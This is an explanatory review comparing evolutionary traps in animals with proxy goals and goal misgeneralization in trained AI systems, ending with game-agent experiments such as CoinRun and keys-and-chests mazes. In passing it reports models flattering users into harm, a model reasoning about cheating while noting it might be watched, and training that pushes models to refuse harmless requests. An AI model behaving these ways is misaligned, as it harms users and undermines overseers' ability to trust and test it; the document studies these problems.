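Kindness to strangers and egg-laying on asphalt both depend on cues that can mislead, but kindness usually benefits someone, while laying eggs on asphalt kills a mayfly's offspring. Seven features of the six cases might explain such differences, and three of them need definitions. A drive has a *repeatable means* if the animal can keep doing the rewarded act after it has stopped leading to the target. A drive's past was *narrow* if it contained few distinguishing situations. The harm from past errors was *lopsided* if one kind of mistake did much more damage than the opposite kind.

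| Case | Open-ended response | One cue | Repeatable means | Narrow past | Late, unseen or fatal feedback | Someone gains | Lopsided past costs | Size of harm | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water insects | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Late | No | Yes | All eggs laid on a road | Fitness |
| Toad predators | No | No | No | Yes | Fatal in some species | No | Unclear | Deaths in 41% of monitor trials; 17% of planigales that attacked | Survival |
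| Prey of imported predators | Untested | No | No | Varies | Often fatal | The predator | Yes | From none to possible extinction | Survival |
| Appetite for food and drugs | Food no, drugs disputed | Food no | Drugs yes | Yes | Late | Sellers | Disputed | About 300 to 800 extra calories a day in three of four trials; dependence in 9 to 68% of users | Health |
| Sexual desire | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unseen by the drive | Slightly | Unclear | 1.6 births per American woman, with 2.1 needed for replacement | Fitness |
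| Social drives | No | Often | No | Partly | Mostly unseen | The person helped | For generosity | Small, often a benefit | Intention or fitness |

Counting the features would be a poor way to predict harm. The social drives have about as many as the water insects, and the toad predators have only two. This is partly because harm depends on the standard used, since generosity can fail when judged by fitness and still do what a designer intended.

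Some columns also vary too little to explain much. Nearly every case involves a narrow range of past conditions and poor feedback, at least for some of the animals. This is unsurprising, because researchers study mismatches where conditions are new and the animals have not corrected themselves. Comparisons where only one feature changes much give better evidence.

### Contrasts that isolate a feature

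Feedback is the feature with the clearest contrasts between cases. Planigales survive toads far more often than monitor lizards do, but the two also differ in size and other ways. Comparisons within a species avoid this problem. Monitors that first met small toads, and quolls that had eaten a nauseating bait, coped better with toads afterwards. Some animals never get the chance to learn this way. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that certain traps give an animal only one opportunity to respond in its life cycle. Mayflies are roughly in this position.

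The best evidence on relying on one cue comes from mosquitoes, which preferred polarized light only when chemical signs of water were missing. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, suggest that animals using several cues may be safer because all the cues would have to mislead them at once. If two cues are each false in 10% of new places, independently of each other, both are false in only 1%. But false cues often occur together. The beer bottles that attracted jewel beetles matched every cue, so the number of cues matters less than whether one object can match them all.

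The evidence about open-ended responses is less direct. Flies landed most on trays that polarized light more strongly than natural water does, while many people like sugar water best at a moderate strength. This fits the idea that open-ended responses are riskier, but flies and people differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare animals of one species whose response curves differ only beyond the natural range.

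Tammar wallabies provide a useful comparison for the effect of a narrow past, because they lost their response to mammalian predators only on islands with no predators at all. Britain's tax on sugary drinks provides one for the effect of sellers. When the tax changed what was profitable, companies changed their recipes, which shows how strongly sellers can shape what people encounter. However, the study measured sugar in drinks, not health.

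The effect of repeatable means is harder to isolate. Contraception let people have sex without births, but Swedish families were already small before the pill, and many people also want children for their own sake. The clearest demonstration is the mathematical model of an artificial agent that stays at a means forever and never moves on to the end.

How harmful each kind of error was in the past mainly predicts the direction of a mistake. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists opposite errors: animals settle in poor habitat and neglect good habitat, and they approach new predators and avoid safe places. None of the other six features explains why one animal is too bold and another too timid. The models of fear and generosity do, but direct tests are scarce. For example, Peysakhovich and Rand's games varied how often cooperation paid but not how much each kind of mistake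 cost.

### Whether a drive diverges and how much harm follows

A new object that resembles an old one tends to trigger the old response. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* uses this to explain both successes, such as prey fleeing from new predators that look like familiar ones, and failures, such as turtles and seabirds swallowing plastic that looks like food. Resemblance therefore helps predict whether a new object will trigger a drive, but the harm depends on what the response leads to.

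Hale and colleagues group the causes of harm under four headings: how likely an animal is to meet a trap, how likely it is to choose the trap, how much the choice costs, and how vulnerable the species is to that cost. For a single choice, a rough version of the first three is

expected loss = P(meet) × P(choose, having met) × cost.

Suppose 30% of female flies come across a road beside a pond, and those that lay on the road lose all their eggs. In hypothetical strain A, attraction to polarized light keeps rising above the natural range of polarization, and 62% of those females choose the road. The strain loses 0.3 × 0.62, or about 19%, of its eggs. In strain B, attraction falls above the natural range, so only 6% of those females choose the road and the strain loses about 2% of its eggs. Strain A would also lose only about 2% if just 3% of its females came across a road. The response curve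 determines how often flies that come across a road lay on it, but the total loss also depends on how many flies come across one.

Hale and colleagues ran more elaborate simulations, in which each population lived in a landscape of 3 to 50 habitat patches that differed in size, quality and position. They turned some patches into traps by making them up to ten times as attractive and lowering survival or breeding there. They ran 3,000 combinations of settings and kept the 2,688 in which the traps worked and the population would have held steady or grown without them.

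In the simulations, traps reduced the population's growth rate by a median of 45%. The share of patches that were traps strongly affected both growth and how long the population was likely to last. The traps' attractiveness mainly affected growth. Animals that travelled further suffered more, possibly because they met more traps. Hale and colleagues conclude that animals face the greatest danger when traps are common, attractive and harmful, a combination they call "triple jeopardy". The simulations showed no threshold like the one in an earlier model of songbirds, which had suggested that populations collapse once traps exceed 30% of the habitat.

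In rare cases, traps helped the population, sometimes because attractive patches that did little damage lay in the middle of the landscape and served as stepping stones between good patches. Helpful traps were 19 times as likely in a set of runs with mobile animals, good habitat, few traps, and losses in survival and breeding below 10%. A strong preference for a worse option therefore does not always harm the whole population. The model can't show how often real drives lead animals into traps, because the researchers placed the traps in the landscape.

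The seven features act at different points in this calculation:

- A narrow past, reliance on one cue and an open-ended response make an animal more likely to choose the wrong option when it meets one.
- Lopsided past costs affect which wrong option it chooses.
- A party that gains can make the wrong option more common or more attractive.
- A repeatable means raises the cost, because one rewarding act can take up the time that the target needs.
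- Feedback affects how many times the animal makes the mistake.

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of errors an animal makes without changing the odds of the first one. An animal that encounters a trap 20 times and chooses it half the time makes ten errors on average. If it learns from its first error and never repeats it, it makes about one. Learning helps only if the animal survives that first error.

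### Whether proxies get worse under pressure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, treat sellers who profit from overeating as one example of a more general pattern. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid residents to kill rats and eventually offered one cent per tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because residents had left them alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

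John and colleagues argue that two conditions together create pressure for a proxy to drift away from its goal:

1. Something rewards or selects people, animals or actions according to the proxy.
2. The system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal.

Suppose a resident who is paid per rat could catch 10 wild rats in a day or raise 30 in a cage. Raising them earns three times as much and leaves every wild rat alive. The same pressure can arise without deliberate cheating. In some fish, females prefer redder males because the red pigment is a sign of health, and males have evolved similar-looking pigments that are easier to make. Selection for redness favours these males too, so redness becomes a less reliable sign of health.

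Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. A company whose sales targets stop tracking profit may go bankrupt, and females that choose mates by easily faked colours may leave fewer descendants, so selection can favour better judges. Some signals are also hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them. John and colleagues expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

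The journal published 20 commentaries alongside the article, and some dispute its examples. One example is the peahen that chooses a mate for his huge tail, even though the tail may be a burden to her sons. Nonacs, a commentator, replies that a peahen's target is descendants, and a son with a showy tail attracts more mates. In another example, John and colleagues suggest that newborn marsupials' race for a limited number of teats favours strong forearms over general health. Nonacs answers that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat if it dies before breeding, so selection should produce a sensible balance.

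John and colleagues respond that no single goal is the correct one. For example, large tails may help each peacock compete while leaving the whole population worse off. The disagreement about contraception also depends on which goal is used as the measure. Pernu, another commentator, observes that even addiction is a success by the standard of the brain's dopamine system.

A different objection is that many proxies hold up well. Burns notes that mental rules of thumb, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, sometimes mislead people but do not seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because memory has no competing goal that would undermine the judgement, whereas Hanoi's residents wanted to keep earning the bounty.

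Warning colours are another durable proxy. Many harmless species imitate the bright colours of poisonous ones, yet predators generally keep avoiding those colours. Nonacs attributes this to the serious harm a predator can suffer if it mistakes a real warning for a false one. An inaccurate proxy can therefore stay in use when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, and the predator may still be better off relying on it.

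In reply to their critics, John and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. In *closed* failure, pursuing a proxy makes the proxy worse. In *open* failure, the proxy is poor for some other reason. The mayflies' failure is open, because laying eggs on a road does not make the road look more like water. The failures of toad predators and naive prey are also open. Snack foods are closer to closed failure, because companies adjust recipes to what people buy. The pressure that John and colleagues describe therefore explains only some of the six cases, mainly those where another party gains and can change what it offers.

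According to John and colleagues, relying more on a proxy can help in open failure but tends to make closed failure worse.

Contraception fits neither kind neatly, because people use it knowingly. A better parallel is the artificial sweetener aspartame, which tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Dieters choose it precisely because it defeats the purpose for which the sweet receptor evolved. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, because a person's higher-level goal makes use of a failure at a lower level.

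### How far six cases can be trusted

Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Suppose three of the cases were clearly harmful and three were not, and each feature was equally likely to be present or absent in any case, regardless of harm. Any one feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the harm perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the seven would is 1 − (63/64)⁷, or about 10%. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because the features come from the same cases they are supposed to explain.

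It is also easy to come up with explanations after the fact. *The evolution of personality disorders* suggests that hyperactivity and wandering attention may have been useful in dangerous natural surroundings and became a disorder once schooling was compulsory. This could be true, but one could tell a similar story about almost any trait that causes trouble in a classroom. The mayfly explanation is stronger because researchers tested it by experiment.

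Research on traps is also biased towards failure. *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* appeared in 2004, when theory implied that a trap would usually drive a local population to extinction but the evidence that traps existed was largely anecdotal. Two years later, Robertson and Hutto found only a few solid examples and concluded that traps were rare, hard to detect, or both. The evidence has since grown, but it comes mostly from land. Swearer, Morris and colleagues report in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have paid traps little attention.

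If drives failed in 100 of 1,000 new environments, and researchers published half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, the literature would contain 50 failures and 45 successes. A true failure rate of 10% would then look like 53%. The six cases therefore can't show how often proxy goals fail. Experiments that compare trained and untrained quolls are less affected by this bias because the researchers report on both groups.

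Researchers also disagree about what past environments were like, including how strongly natural water polarizes light and how often early humans encountered strangers or plant drugs. This uncertainty makes it easy to call a past environment narrow just because a drive failed, and narrowness then can't predict which drives will fail.

There is also much less research on why traps work than on where they occur. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) write in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* that the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps are poorly understood. *Rapid environmental change in games* adds that few mathematical models try to explain why some animals respond well to sudden change and others badly.

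Finally, the seven features all concern a drive or its surroundings, so they may miss problems that arise when the animal itself changes. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites for ten generations, selecting them by which host plant they chose. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at both the start and the end, but the preference became harmful as they adapted. An AI system whose abilities change while its goals stay the same could have a similar problem.

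### Predictions for AI systems

Each feature suggests a prediction about when an AI system's learned goal will diverge from its designers' intention, or how harmful the divergence will be. The grades in the table describe only the biological evidence:

- **Good:** experiments in more than one species changed this feature and little else.
- **Fair:** there is one such experiment, or there are comparisons with an obvious rival explanation.
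- **Weak:** the support comes mainly from models, or from evidence with several rival explanations.

| Feature | Prediction | Measurement | Result that would count against it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended response | An agent that responds more to stronger cues in training will prefer an exaggerated cue to the real goal | Strengthen the cue beyond the training range and offer the real goal beside it | The response levels off or falls outside the training range | Fair |
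| One cue | An agent that uses several independent cues will diverge less when one becomes false | Train agents to use one, two or three cues, then make one false | All the agents fail equally often | Fair |
| Repeatable means | An agent will repeat a rewarded step instead of finishing the task if nothing limits the repeats | Remove the limit after training and count repeats and finished tasks | The agent finishes as often as before | Weak |
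| Narrow past | Divergence will fall as training includes more distinguishing situations | Vary their share while keeping the amount of training fixed | Divergence stays the same | Fair |
| Poor feedback | An agent will repeat a harmful error more often if the penalty is late or hidden | Vary the delay and visibility of the penalty and count repeated errors | The count does not change | Good |
| Someone gains | Failures will be more common where somebody profits from finding them | Compare random unfamiliar inputs with inputs that a motivated person has searched for | The search finds no more failures than chance does | Fair |
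| Lopsided past costs | In unclear new situations, an agent will lean towards the mistake that training penalized less | Train copies with opposite penalties and give them the same unclear cases | Both copies lean the same way | Weak |

The prediction about narrow training needs care, because training can be varied without including any distinguishing situations. For example, a thousand mazes with different walls contain none if the reward is always in the same corner. An experimenter would have to vary the training's variety and its distinguishing situations separately.

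The experimenter has to check that an agent uses all the cues. If colour and shape always agree in training, the agent may learn only colour, and shape will then give no protection.

The feedback prediction applies directly only to systems that can still learn, either from further training or from what happens during a task. If a system can't learn, its developers have to learn instead, and they need timely feedback just as an animal in an evolutionary trap does.

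Someone who gains from a system's failures could have a large effect even if the system rarely fails. If one unfamiliar input in 1,000 causes a failure, an ordinary user who enters one unfamiliar input has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Someone who tries 1,000 different unfamiliar inputs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it until the developers fix the problem.

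## Whether findings about evolution apply to trained AI systems

The seven predictions assume that what made animal drives fail will also make learned goals fail in AI systems. That inference has four premises:

1. Natural selection gave animals and people proxy goals instead of the target.
2. Certain features explain why some of those proxy goals did harm in new conditions.
3. Training also gives AI systems proxy goals.
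4. Training is enough like selection that the same features will matter.

Cannell and Sotala object to calling modern humans a failure, but neither claims that people pursue genetic fitness for its own sake. The first premise is therefore fairly secure, and the dispute is over how much we can infer from it about trained AI systems.

### A target that nobody could think about

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that selection could not have made people value genetic fitness. None of their ancestors had the concept, so none could come to care about it. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and these ancestors did not differ in whether they valued fitness. People mostly come to value things they form ideas of early in life, such as food and other people.

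If Pope is right, the human example is weak evidence about systems that can represent their target. Suppose someone is 50% confident that such learners usually adopt the target and 50% confident that they usually adopt a proxy. Humans would almost certainly have ended up with proxies either way, say with a probability of 95% if the first view is true and 99% if the second is. Learning that they did should raise this person's confidence in the second view only from 50% to 51%.

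The argument doesn't cover every animal case. A mayfly could avoid laying eggs on asphalt without any idea of fitness. It would only need a second way to detect water, such as smell, which mosquitoes use.

### What successes and failures are evidence for

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, argues that evolution's successes are clearer evidence than its failures about which aims can be instilled, which bears on the second premise. Selection favours only reproduction, but it gave people many narrower aims, such as avoiding rotten smells. A process that favoured avoiding rotten smells directly should do at least as well, so this success is evidence that such an aim can be instilled. A failure is ambiguous because the aim may have been hard to instil, or it may have mattered too little to reproduction for selection to favour it.

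Dynomight scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven aims, taken from a 2010 psychological model that ties each one to reproduction. Using an existing model was meant to avoid picking aims that suit the answer. Status gets 10 out of 10, physical needs such as food 9.5, parenting 7, and friends and family 6. The average across all seven is 8.2. Dynomight admits to making up the numbers. The model also describes what people are already known to want, so high scores were likely.

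Before toads arrived, selection could not favour predators that avoided them, so the predators' deaths don't show that avoidance is hard to evolve. Red-bellied blacksnakes later seem to have evolved it. For AI, such failures are evidence of what happens when training leaves out situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, but they are poor evidence of how well training would work if a developer included those situations.

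Dynomight still finds a failure at another level, because people pursue most of the narrower aims but doing so no longer leads to reproduction. A developer could likewise break a broad intention down into rewards that match it only under training conditions. Dynomight thinks intelligence makes this worse, because a creature that can plan finds more ways to satisfy the narrower aims without achieving the broad one.

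### Whether training produces proxies

The third premise doesn't depend on evidence from animals. Soares and Yudkowsky argue for it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). When people rate a language model's answers, the ratings are equally consistent with the goal of helping the user and the goal of getting the user to say that the model helped. Soares and Yudkowsky think current models have learned something closer to the second goal, because models have flattered users even when this fed psychosis.

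The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure that models' goals will be so alien. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith explains that developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. The model therefore has ideas such as honesty and harmlessness well before it reaches its final form, whereas human ancestors never had the idea of fitness. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks an idea learned early is more likely to shape the system's goals.

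Soares and Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They point out that a system can predict friendly behaviour without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

Pretraining seems to remove one cause of humans' failure to pursue genetic fitness, since a model can have a concept of its intended goal. But the ratings are still ambiguous, because a model that has the concept of helping people also has the concept of pleasing them. How models behave in unfamiliar conditions is better evidence than either argument. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in those conditions as a sign that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. Research on evolutionary traps is similarly biased towards failures.

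### What the human example adds

If many goals always fit the same training, the human example may add little. The toy assistant that booked Alice an expensive night flight already proves that a learner can match every past choice and still have the wrong goal. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) accepts evolution as an existence proof of this kind. But he thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to show whether a particular kind of system is likely to fail.

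The general argument leaves open which of the goals that fit its training a learner will adopt, and how much harm that goal will do. Animal cases would be useful if they helped to answer those questions, but Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can answer them. According to a paraphrase of their book in Overcoming Bias's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, you can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how selection or training shaped it. If so, most of the seven predictions should fail. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained are a small piece of evidence against this view, because their choices were mostly predictable.

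### Whether training resembles selection

Pope objects mainly to the fourth premise. Selection shapes a human mind only indirectly, through a genome that sets up innate rewards and a way of learning. The mind then develops through experience. AI training adjusts the system's parameters directly, which is closer to what learning does in a brain. Pope argues that once we know a person's innate rewards, way of learning and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution.

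Evolution is also much slower than learning in the brain. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the mix of genes once. Pope roughly weighted the evidence on how training relates to goals, giving 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and the rest to other sources. Pope later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

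Pope adds that people born today learn from modern life from the beginning, rather than entering it with minds formed in ancestral surroundings. They therefore resemble a new system trained on new data more than an old system applied to new data.

This objection is strong where learning shapes much of the behaviour, as it does with human values. It is weaker for a mayfly, which has had no chance to learn from laying eggs before. Its response to polarized light was already fixed when it reached the road, much as a trained model's parameters are fixed when it gets an unfamiliar input. Some of the animal evidence also comes from learning rather than selection. Quolls learned to avoid toads from one bad meal, and training led pigeons to peck most at a colour they had never seen.

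Proxies still arise under Pope's comparison. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a relative, because they act on values they have already learned. Pope counts this as a misalignment between people and the reward that trained them. The reward is itself a proxy for fitness, since *Biomimetic alignment* describes reward signals as the brain's estimates of what is worth pursuing. Two gaps can therefore arise in humans, one between fitness and reward and another between reward and learned values. Corresponding gaps exist in AI, where the first leads to reward hacking and the second to goal misgeneralization.

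### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes, who had criticised the comparison with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), agrees with Pope that it is a poor match and offers a closer one, in which the genome corresponds to the training code that programmers write and a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings.

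Byrnes then replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer, Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible drives, including an aversion to injury and a hunger-dependent liking for sweet food. Ev tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds they do well, and leaves.

In Byrnes's story, Ev returns in 2025 to find people taking drugs to suppress their hunger, using hormonal birth control and exploring video-game landscapes from indoors. Ev's other creatures had mostly caused surprises when something else, such as a cooling climate, changed their surroundings. Humans changed their own surroundings by inventing things and building on earlier inventions. Byrnes expects AI systems that can do the same to create unfamiliar conditions for themselves and surprise their designers too.

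The story improves on the usual comparison because Ev, like a developer, chooses the rewards and then lets the learning run. It also identifies a danger that the seven features largely miss, since roads, toads and foxes all came from outside. But it draws on a single history, in which much of what was learned still worked in new conditions. A commenter on the review pointed out that people still avoid pain and injury, even though many of the threats, such as car accidents, are new.

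Other writers draw the analogy differently. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reverses Pope's comparison. Buckman likens evolution to *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves performance, and human learning to what a model picks up from the text it is currently processing. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens training to breeding, where a person decides which traits to favour. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that continued, careful breeding for friendliness would plausibly keep working until far beyond current human abilities.

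Breeding is a better match for AI training than natural selection is, in that breeders have intentions and can change course. But they can still select only for what they notice, and breeders who favoured flat faces in dogs produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

### Whether the differences make AI safer

Soares and Yudkowsky agree that training differs greatly from selection and warn against loose biological analogies, but they think the differences make kindness in AI less likely. Everything selection built into humans had to fit into a genome of 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes. Early humans did better if they seemed to be good friends, and genes for real friendship took less space than complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent has room for those instructions, since Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes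 per parameter, more than 1,000 times as much as the genome.

*Human Values Are Contingent* also speculates about how empathy began. Human ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use its own brain as a model of the others. An AI system is built so differently from a brain that this shortcut would work less well for predicting people.

These arguments weaken the encouraging precedent of human kindness more than they weaken the lessons from failed drives. They aren't decisive. Gradient descent keeps some bias towards simple solutions, as Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge, and honesty may be simpler than a large collection of lies for a network too.

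*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a system that shared many human desires but lacked a crucial one would probably cause a catastrophe if it became powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted. Carlsmith broadly accepts this for a system that remakes the world to suit itself, but thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Such a system could have odd goals and still be safe, provided it behaves well in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

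In a later talk, Carlsmith compared this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make, such as labelling a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus. In terms of the expected loss from a trap, Carlsmith's point is that a strange goal does little damage if the system rarely meets a situation in which the goal leads to a harmful choice. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power if they have strange drives.

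### Which of the seven predictions carry over

The table separates findings that would hold for any learner from those that depended on genes. The ratings are judgements of how well each prediction applies to AI, not of how strong the animal evidence is.

| Feature | Does it hold without genes? | What genes added in the animal cases | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow past | Yes | No preparation for conditions yet to come | Well |
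| Lopsided past costs | Yes | Little | Well |
| Repeatable means | Yes, if the learner maximizes reward | Satiation, which limits the harm | Well |
| Someone gains | Yes | Drives that change more slowly than products | Well |
| One cue | Partly | Room for only a few simple cues | Partly |
| Open-ended response | Depends on the learner's design | The wiring of the senses | Partly |
| Poor feedback | Only if the system can still learn | Correction by death, over generations | Partly |

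This order is almost the reverse of a ranking by strength of animal evidence. Feedback has the best support in animals, but much of that evidence comes from animals that keep learning, while many AI systems have fixed parameters once they are in use. Repeatable means and lopsided costs have the weakest support in animals, but the mathematics behind them doesn't assume that the system is an animal.

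The prediction that proxy goals formed in a narrow range of environments can fail in new ones applies to any training method that judges only behaviour. Natural selection differs from AI training in that it has no foresight. A developer who anticipates a misleading case, like the asphalt roads that mayflies mistake for water, can include its equivalent in the training.

If one kind of error is penalized more heavily than another, any system trained to make the better choice on average should lean toward the error with the smaller penalty. Suppose training penalizes a language model nine times as heavily for a harmful answer as for a needless refusal. Refusing is then the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the model should turn down many unfamiliar requests that are harmless. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. Training may not find the best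 threshold, but it should push the model toward it.

Pursuing a means that can be repeated may be more dangerous in AI systems than in animals, because a program does not become sated unless a developer builds that in.

People can search any system for failures they can profit from. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists findings from machine learning that have parallels in evolution, including arms races in which the attacker can usually beat the defence. But developers can change every copy of a model at once, and nobody can change every person's appetite for snacks that way.

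Evolved animals' reliance on a single cue applies less clearly to AI systems. Soares and Yudkowsky explain that it was easier for genes to link pleasure to a taste than to an idea such as nutrition. They also describe beavers that plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. A neural network can represent many more cues, and a commenter on Byrnes's review argues that goals built from concepts generalize further than goals tied to simple sensory signals. Still, gradient descent tends to settle on whatever most easily improves performance, which can be a single cue.

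Whether a network's response keeps growing as a cue gets stronger depends on how the network is built. Many networks use units that compute max(0, x), which keeps growing as x grows. Others use functions such as tanh x, which never exceeds 1. Two networks could therefore respond alike throughout the training range but very differently to a much stronger cue.

A quoll that learns from nausea resembles an AI system that gets further training after a mistake. The selection that changed the blacksnakes is far slower, and AI developers do not need to copy it. A model with fixed parameters can still adjust within a conversation, but it will not retain what it learned for the next one unless somebody stores the lesson or retrains the model.

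### Inspecting, testing and retraining

Unlike natural selection, developers can examine a system's inner workings, test it in conditions it was not trained on, and retrain it before anyone relies on it.

Each of these tools has limits. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find recognisable ideas inside models, but these findings are a biased sample because recognisable ideas are easier to find and report. Tests miss rare failures. If a system fails in one situation in 10,000, a developer who tries 1,000 random situations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Retraining on the failures that tests reveal adds only some of the missing situations that would distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

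An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, which none of the animals could do. Carlsmith quotes an OpenAI model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which the model considered that someone might be watching.

Byrnes supports testing but doubts that it can justify high confidence in a system that keeps learning, because the system will later have ideas and options that no test included. Byrnes expects more from supervision during use, since Ev's worst mistake was arguably leaving humans unsupervised for 100,000 years. Developers might also find the idea they want inside a trained system and make it the system's explicit goal. Ev never did this with fitness, so human history can't show how well it would work.

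Selection could also start to act on AI systems. Dynomight worries that if systems learn from one another, the ideas that spread furthest will be those that encourage copying, regardless of what the developers rewarded. Findings about evolution would then apply much more directly.

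## Game-playing agents with controlled training conditions

A researcher who builds a game decides exactly what an agent encounters in training, whereas nobody can list the conditions that shaped a mayfly's response to light. Researchers can therefore use games to test several of the seven predictions directly, especially the prediction that divergence will fall as training includes more situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

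### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

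An agent that ignores the coin still collects it in many levels, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

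In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose judging harm by whether the outcome is worse than if nobody had deployed an agent. An idle CoinRun agent collects nothing, so by that standard an agent that runs past the coin does no harm. The same is true of every game in this section, because none of the tasks deducts points. These experiments can show when agents diverge from the intended goal, but they provide little evidence about how much damage a divergence would do elsewhere.

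"Run to the end" also only roughly describes what the CoinRun agents learned. The training method combines a *critic*, which estimates how many more points the agent can expect, with an *actor*, which chooses actions and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. An actor that sought the highest estimates would have stopped at the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a proxy for high estimates from the critic. People's learned values can similarly depart from innate rewards, which are themselves only proxies for fitness.

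### Colours, keys and chests

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, but the agent mostly followed colour, so shape gave little protection as a second cue. The result leaves open whether an agent that used both cues would be safer.

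In the other experiment, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned points. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

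This is close to the test for a repeatable means, because the limit on useful keys disappeared after training and the agent kept collecting them. The keys had never carried a reward of their own, unlike the means in the model of an agent that treats a means as an end. The agent seems to have learned to pursue them only because they reliably led to a reward. The number of keys was still finite, so the agent wasted time but could not collect keys forever.

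### Variety and distinguishing levels

The agent in the repeat of CoinRun trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts. This variety taught it to handle new layouts but not to prefer the coin to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and they did so more often still when the percentage was higher.

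CoinRun thus separates the effect of varied experience from the effect of experience that penalizes the relevant mistake, which the studies of wild prey could not do. If the same pattern holds for prey, the number of predator species in their past should matter less than whether any of those species penalized the mistake that a new predator would exploit.

Training doesn't have to cover every new situation. Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. The results were less encouraging in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find cheese in the top right corner and others to find it anywhere in a region around that corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent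 heading for the corner still comes close to cheese near it, so the proxy stays useful for longer as the region grows.

### Choosing levels by regret

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes three tasks in which a mouse moves through a small maze. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing mazes.

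| Task | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

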